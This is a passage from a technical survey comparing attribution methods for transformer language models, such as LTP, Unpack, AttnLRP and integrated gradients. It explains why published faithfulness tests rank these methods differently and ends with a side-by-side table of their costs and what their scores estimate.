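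For other purposes, an attribution method should credit the model's generated reasoning itself. Someone looking for an arithmetic error, for example, needs to know which step led to the wrong answer, even if a prompt token ultimately caused the error. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* lets the choice of sources depend on the task, and covers both context attribution, which scores supplied text, and thought attribution, which scores the model's own earlier reasoning.

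Researchers also use scores for generated tokens in training. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* measures each token's influence on the final answer with integrated gradients, then scores segments by the size of the influence and the consistency of its direction. Only a small part of a long trace contributes much to the answer, so training on the whole trace can teach a model to copy its repetitive parts. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* traces flow from the question through the generated tokens to the answer, with attention weights as capacities, to decide which tokens should get more credit in reinforcement learning. Both methods need scores on the generated tokens, so they can't pass all the credit back to the prompt.

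If the model always takes the most probable token, the prompt fully determines the reasoning, and generated tokens are mediators in the same sense as hidden states. If it samples, chance is another cause. Suppose the model samples a step that had a probability of 0.02, and this leads it to a wrong answer. Passing all of that step's credit to the prompt would overstate the prompt's influence, but a table whose rows add up to 1 leaves no share for chance.

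Text from outside the model, such as a search result inserted during reasoning, is an input because the model did not choose its words. But the model wrote the search query, so an earlier prompt token may have influenced which result came back. Attribution within the transformer cannot trace this influence because it passes through the search engine. Measuring it requires changing the prompt and running the search again.

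## Why different tests rank the methods differently

Published tests rank different attribution methods as the most faithful. Information Flow Routes, for example, nearly ties for first place in one test and does worse than a random ranking in another. Part of the reason is that the tests intervene in different ways, such as removing a token, blanking out its embedding or swapping it for another word. A method's scores can predict the effect of one intervention well and another badly.

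### What each test measures

The most common test removes tokens in order of their scores and records the output after each removal. With a good ranking, the output should fall quickly when the highest-scoring tokens go first and stay high for as long as possible when the lowest-scoring tokens go first. The result is the area between the two output curves.

In the original three-token model, the tokens' exact effects are 0.9, 1.8 and 1.0, and the output is 3.7. Suppose that an attribution method makes one mistake and ranks x₃ ahead of x₂. The test would score the exact ranking and this one as follows:

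| Ranking | Output, highest score first | Output, lowest score first | Area between the curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: x₂, x₃, x₁ | 3.7, 1.9, 0.9, 0 | 3.7, 2.8, 1.8, 0 | 0.60 |
| Swapped: x₃, x₂, x₁ | 3.7, 2.7, 0.9, 0 | 3.7, 2.8, 1.0, 0 | 0.07 |

Swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the test result by almost nine tenths. The sizes of the scores a method assigns don't affect the result, so doubling them all would leave it unchanged.

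Jantsch and colleagues use two measures, disruption and recovery. Disruption is the area under the first curve and should be low. For recovery, they keep only the top-scoring tokens and blank out the rest, which should leave the output high. Keeping the top two of three tokens is the same as removing the lowest one, so recovery traces the second curve in reverse. Their total score is recovery minus disruption, which is again an area between two curves. On factual prompts with Llama 2 7B Chat, LTP had a recovery of 34.41 and a disruption of 5.60, for a total of 28.81.

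A leave-one-out test correlates the tokens' influence scores with the effects of removing each token on its own. Unlike the area between curves, it can take the sizes of the scores into account, but it never removes two tokens together.

A replacement test swaps a token for a similar one, such as "Needle" for "Tower". Blanking out an embedding removes everything the token supplied, while a replacement changes only what distinguishes the two words. Suppose that the first entry of an embedding indicates that the token is a noun, the second indicates which noun, and the output is the sum of all the entries:

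| | Embedding | Replacement | Gradient times input | Effect of zeroing | Effect of replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | (4, 1) | (4, 0) | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Token B | (1, 2) | (1, −1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Gradient times input predicts the effects of zeroing exactly, but it ranks the tokens in the wrong order for replacement. The model is linear, so this isn't an approximation error. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline would give the same scores, and so the same wrong ranking.

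Some researchers instead check whether the top-scoring token is the one a human would expect, such as the subject that determines a verb's form. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) reports that ALTI-Logit agreed with such linguistic evidence better than common gradient and erasure methods did. Erasure methods would still do well in a test of removal effects, almost by definition, because they score a token by measuring what happens when it is missing. Agreeing with linguistic evidence is therefore a different property from predicting the effect of removing a token.

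### Two removal tests that disagree

Jantsch and colleagues tested input attribution on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with factual statements (Known 1000), reading comprehension (SQuAD v2.0) and film reviews (IMDb). These are the total scores:

| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |

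LTP scored highest on all three datasets, but its lead over averaging the attention weights ranged from 2.4 points on SQuAD to 18.6 on IMDb. On Known 1000, a random ranking scored 8.56 and Information Flow Routes scored −4.27. A negative total means the output was better preserved without the method's top tokens than with only those tokens.

None of the baselines is an LRP method. This gap matters because LTP computes nearly the same token scores as AttnLRP if its mixing weights match AttnLRP's splits. The table shows that LTP beats attention and integrated gradients, but not whether it beats LRP.

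Chen and colleagues did include LRP when they tested Unpack on GPT-2 small, with 300 sentences from the Pile, a large collection of training text:

| Method | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Unpack | 0.085 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 |
| Random ranking | −0.001 |

Unpack did better than chance on every sentence, but its lead over Information Flow Routes is tiny.

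Both experiments zero the embeddings and measure an area between two curves, so the basic design doesn't explain why Information Flow Routes does so well in one and so badly in the other. The details may differ. If both curves cover the full range from no tokens removed to all of them, a random ranking should score about zero, as it does in Chen and colleagues' test. The random score of 8.56 in the other test suggests that disruption and recovery cover different ranges there. But this wouldn't explain how a useful ranking could score below random.

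The tests also use different models and texts. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and ordinary MLPs, while Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and gated MLPs. Information Flow Routes does not account for which answer the model gave. This may matter little on ordinary sentences, where many predictions depend on nearby words, but more on a factual prompt, where the answer depends on the subject.

Third, the two groups may have computed different scores under the same name. Ferrando and Voita designed the method to extract a graph of important links. They took ALTI's formula for the strength of a link but not its procedure for carrying shares through the whole model. Getting a score for each token therefore requires an extra step, which can be done in more than one way. No published experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

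### Same model, different winner

The conflict between AttnLRP and CP-LRP is easier to analyse because several studies compared the two on similar models. AttnLRP did better in the Unpack test. In BERT, *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* found the opposite, with a correlation of 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP on SST film reviews. One might blame the difference between GPT-2 and BERT, but the grammar task in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* covers both models and reverses both results:

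| Model | Test | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Token removal on Pile sentences | 0.049 | 0.066 |
| GPT-2 small | Rank of the verb's subject | 0.706 | 0.634 |
| BERT | Correlation with leave-one-out effects | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| BERT | Rank of the verb's subject | 0.637 | 0.705 |

The difference between GPT-2 and BERT can't alone explain which rule wins, because each model would then have the same winner in both rows. The task, the measure or both must also matter.

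The mechanism is known for the name task. The second "John" steers attention away from that name, so it should count against "John" as the answer. Chen and colleagues compared its credit toward the "John" logit with the credit an unrelated name received in the same position in control prompts. Unpack gave the repeated name 7.3, slightly less than the 8.7 for an unrelated name. CP-LRP, which freezes attention, gave the repeated name 26.2 and an unrelated name 2.5, so it treated the repetition as strong support for "John". CP-LRP therefore clearly fails the name test, although it does best on the grammar test with the same GPT-2 model.

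Changing only the task can be enough to reverse a ranking. Huang and Chan removed tokens from the input of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 5% at a time from the highest score down, and measured how readily the predicted label flipped. Higher numbers are better:

| Task | Last-layer attention | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.257 | 0.193 | 0.169 | 0.177 |
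| Single review sentences (SST-2) | 0.331 | 0.306 | 0.282 | 0.287 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 0.239 | 0.296 | 0.285 | 0.229 |

With the same model and removal procedure, attention beats both gradient methods on the IMDb reviews but loses to both on the BoolQ questions. A paper that used only one of these datasets would therefore recommend a different method depending on which it used.

Tests can also differ in what they let the model recompute. Huang and Chan introduced Grad-ELLM, which weights each token's value vector by its attention score and the gradient. On one of their two models, Grad-ELLM ranked first of nine methods, including random scores, when they removed high-scoring words and let the model recompute attention, but seventh when they held the attention weights at their original values. One would expect frozen attention to favor CP-LRP and recomputed attention to favor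 methods that trace effects through the queries and keys, but Huang and Chan tested no LRP methods.

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested AttnLRP on 350 SQuAD questions with Llama 3.1 8B in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*. They hid tokens with the attention mask instead of zeroing embeddings, and used two kinds of measure. One checked whether high scores fell on the answer in the supplied text. The other compared how closely the output matched the original after removing high-scoring tokens and after removing low-scoring ones. AttnLRP scored far higher than rollout on both, with 0.565 against 0.147 for finding the answer and 0.323 against 0.082 for removal. AtMan, a method that suppresses attention to each token and measures the effect, found the answer much better than rollout did (0.315) but scored slightly lower on removal (0.055, with overlapping error margins). Even on the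 same questions, one method can be better than another at finding the answer without scoring higher on removal.

### How a test adds up its results

Huang and Chan set out to correct an older test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its influence score and measures how much of the original prediction remains. On IMDb, random scores got 0.132 and integrated gradients got 0.089. Random scores did better because they were larger on average, so the model had about 80 words to read instead of 18.

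Huang and Chan fixed this by raising each method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. Random scores then had the lowest average on this measure for both models. But most methods outperformed random scores only when the model kept more than half of the words. Either the task needs a lot of context, or the methods rank the most important words badly.

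Rankings also depend on how a test spaces its measurements. Arora and colleagues point out that the main score on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark adds up area on a linear scale of circuit size. Half of that scale covers circuits with 50% to 100% of the components, so large circuits dominate the result. They therefore added a second measure on a logarithmic scale, where circuits with 0.1% to 10% of the components account for two thirds of the range. The same choice arises when a test ranks tokens. A method that finds the three decisive words in a long document but orders the rest badly would do much better on a logarithmic scale than on a linear one.

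### Inputs that the model never saw in training

A language model trains on real text, so it never processes a zero embedding during training. If zeroing a token's embedding changes the output, the change may come from losing the token's information or from giving the model an input unlike anything in training.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) measured the second effect in BERT and RoBERTa. They removed the same random tokens in five ways and compared the models' accuracy. Since the missing information was the same each time, any difference had to come from the removal method. The two methods that reduced accuracy least were replacing the token with BERT's mask symbol, which is used in training, and applying an attention mask that stops other positions from attending to the token. With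 BERT on SST-2, zeroing the embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask symbol did.

They then trained new models on every example plus a copy of it with most of its tokens removed. The gap between removal methods almost disappeared, and accuracy on complete inputs fell by 0.7 points.

The training also reversed some rankings. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Hase and colleagues kept only the tokens that each method chose and measured how much confidence the model lost, so a smaller loss is better. With standard models, the loss was 11.93 points for Anchors, which searches for a few tokens that are enough to fix the prediction, and 20.00 for LIME, which fits a linear model to random removals. With the specially trained models, it was 30.96 for Anchors and 27.08 for LIME. Because these are different models, the second ranking doesn't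 correct the first, but the reversal shows that a method's lead can depend on how a model handles incomplete text.

Hase and colleagues argue that a model's reaction to kinds of input it never learned from depends heavily on its random starting weights and training settings. A test on such inputs therefore partly measures something other than how the model uses the evidence in a text, which is what users expect an explanation to show. Both removal tables above depend on zeroed embeddings, but the experiments by Hase and colleagues used classifiers from 2021, so they don't establish how much these embeddings distort the results for GPT-2 or Llama.

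Gradients do much worse in tests that replace tokens than in tests that blank them out. *RIFT* (2026) reports that gradient times input had a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.33 with the effects of replacing tokens in its synthetic prompts, well below RIFT's own figures. But gradient times input compared well with integrated gradients when Liu and colleagues tested both by zeroing embeddings.

The two results are compatible. Gradient times input estimates the effect of zeroing the input, so a zeroing test measures the quantity it approximates. For a replacement, the corresponding estimate would multiply the gradient by the difference between the embeddings of the original and replacement tokens, as attribution patching does. That might raise the correlations considerably, but the gradient method would then use information about the replacement that RIFT doesn't. Errors in the gradient, such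 as from saturated attention, could also account for part of the gap.

### Researchers who test their own methods

LTP, Unpack, RIFT and Grad-ELLM each did well in tests run by its own developers, who also chose the models, datasets, measures and competing methods.

Sometimes a method has an advantage because of how the comparison was run. Grad-ELLM combines scores from several layers, and Huang and Chan tried 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers for each model and dataset, then kept the number that did best under the same evaluation protocol as the main comparison. Most of the competing methods ran with a software library's default settings. Part of Grad-ELLM's lead may therefore come from tuning, though the lead could still be real.

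There is no comparable evidence about the LTP and Unpack results, and a paper's own method doesn't always win. In Lan and colleagues' removal test, AttnLRP was slightly ahead of their own method when they measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as the model predicts text less well. In Jantsch and colleagues' experiment on components, attribution patching had a higher recovery than LTP. The choice of competitors probably matters more than any hidden favouritism, since the comparison with LTP left out LRP, the method most closely related to it.

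### What a fairer test needs

A better test would start with natural replacements. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a trained generator to rewrite parts of the input so that it still resembles text the model knows. Conclusions about the attribution methods were consistent across different generators but not across cruder ways of replacing tokens, especially for instruction-tuned models used without further training. The methods also performed significantly differently on those models than on models trained for the specific task, so a result for a specialised classifier may not carry over to a general chatbot.

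Even with natural replacements, researchers must choose which word to insert, so they should try at least two replacements for each token and report how well the effects agree, as in the evaluation of RIFT.

The competing methods also need to be tested on the same prompts. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* tested ALTI-Logit, variants of LRP and two gradient methods on the same annotated sentences with BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3, and its data and code are public. Nobody has yet compared LTP, Unpack, RIFT and both LRP rules on a shared set of prompts.

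Annotations show which word should matter, and an intervention can confirm that it does. In "The keys to the cabinet", changing "keys" to "key" keeps the phrase natural and should switch the model's preference from "are" to "is". If the preference switches, "keys" is both linguistically correct and causally confirmed as the answer. If it doesn't, the model may be relying on another word, and a test shouldn't penalize an attribution method for identifying that word.

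Even a careful test can't produce a ranking that holds for every purpose. Arora and colleagues discuss a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues about methods, such as integrated gradients, that meet two common requirements: the scores add up to the change in the output from a baseline, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. The theorem shows that such methods can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes in its input. A test therefore has to specify the change whose effect the scores should predict.

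### The methods side by side

Running time matters when a user has many outputs to explain. For a film review on Llama 3.1 8B, Huang and Chan measured 0.31 seconds for attention, 0.63 for gradient times input, 6.45 for integrated gradients with 16 steps, and 45.2 seconds for a method that blanks out tokens one at a time. RIFT's path search takes a few milliseconds once the model has computed its attention weights.

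In the table, "frozen" means a token gets no credit for changing where the model attends. A signed method can show that a token worked against the answer.

| Method | Source of the weights | Attention frozen? | Signed? | Cost per explanation | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | None; direct measurement | No | Yes | One run per token | Effect of removing one token |
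| Patching | None; direct measurement | No | Yes | One run per hidden state | Effect of a value from another prompt |
| Gradient times input | Local slopes | No | Yes | One forward and one backward pass | First-order effect of zeroing the embedding |
| Integrated gradients | Slopes averaged between baseline and input | No | Yes | One forward and one backward pass per step | Share of the change from the baseline |
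| CP-LRP | Shares of each sum | Yes | Yes | One forward and one backward pass | Contribution through copied values |
| AttnLRP | Shares of each sum, equal splits at products, softmax slopes | No | Yes | One forward and one backward pass | Contribution, with partial credit for steering attention |
| LTP | Linearised layers and chosen mixing weights | No, by default | Yes | One forward and one backward pass | Contribution to the chosen logit |
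| DeltaTrace | Slopes between two runs | No | Yes | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Share of the change when all scored tokens are replaced |
| Unpack | Shares of each hidden state, equal query, key and value branches | No | Yes | One forward pass and one backward sweep | Contribution over all paths |
| Rollout | Average attention plus a fixed half for the residual stream | Yes | No | One forward pass | Total attention over all paths, for any answer |
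| Attention flow | Same as rollout, used as capacities | Yes | No | One forward pass and a slow flow calculation | Capacity of the routes to the output |
| ALTI-Logit | Closeness of each vector to the sum, plus the answer's direction | Yes | Yes | One forward pass | Approximate contribution to the answer's logit |
| Information Flow Routes | Closeness of each vector to the sum | Yes | No | One forward pass | Part in building the final hidden state |
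| RIFT | Attention weights, used as conductances | Yes | No | One forward pass and a path search | Strength of the best single path |
| ContextCite | Regression on random removals | No | Yes | 32 or more runs | Average effect of removing a source |
| AT2 | One fitted coefficient per head | No recursion | Yes | One forward pass after training | Predicted effect of removing a source |
| Attribution graphs | Trained transcoder features | Yes | Links yes, usual node ranking no | About one backward pass per active feature, after training | Influence inside the replacement model |
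| CAGE | Scores from any other method, made positive and normalised | Depends on that method | No | One attribution per generated token | Share of credit, including credit through generated text |
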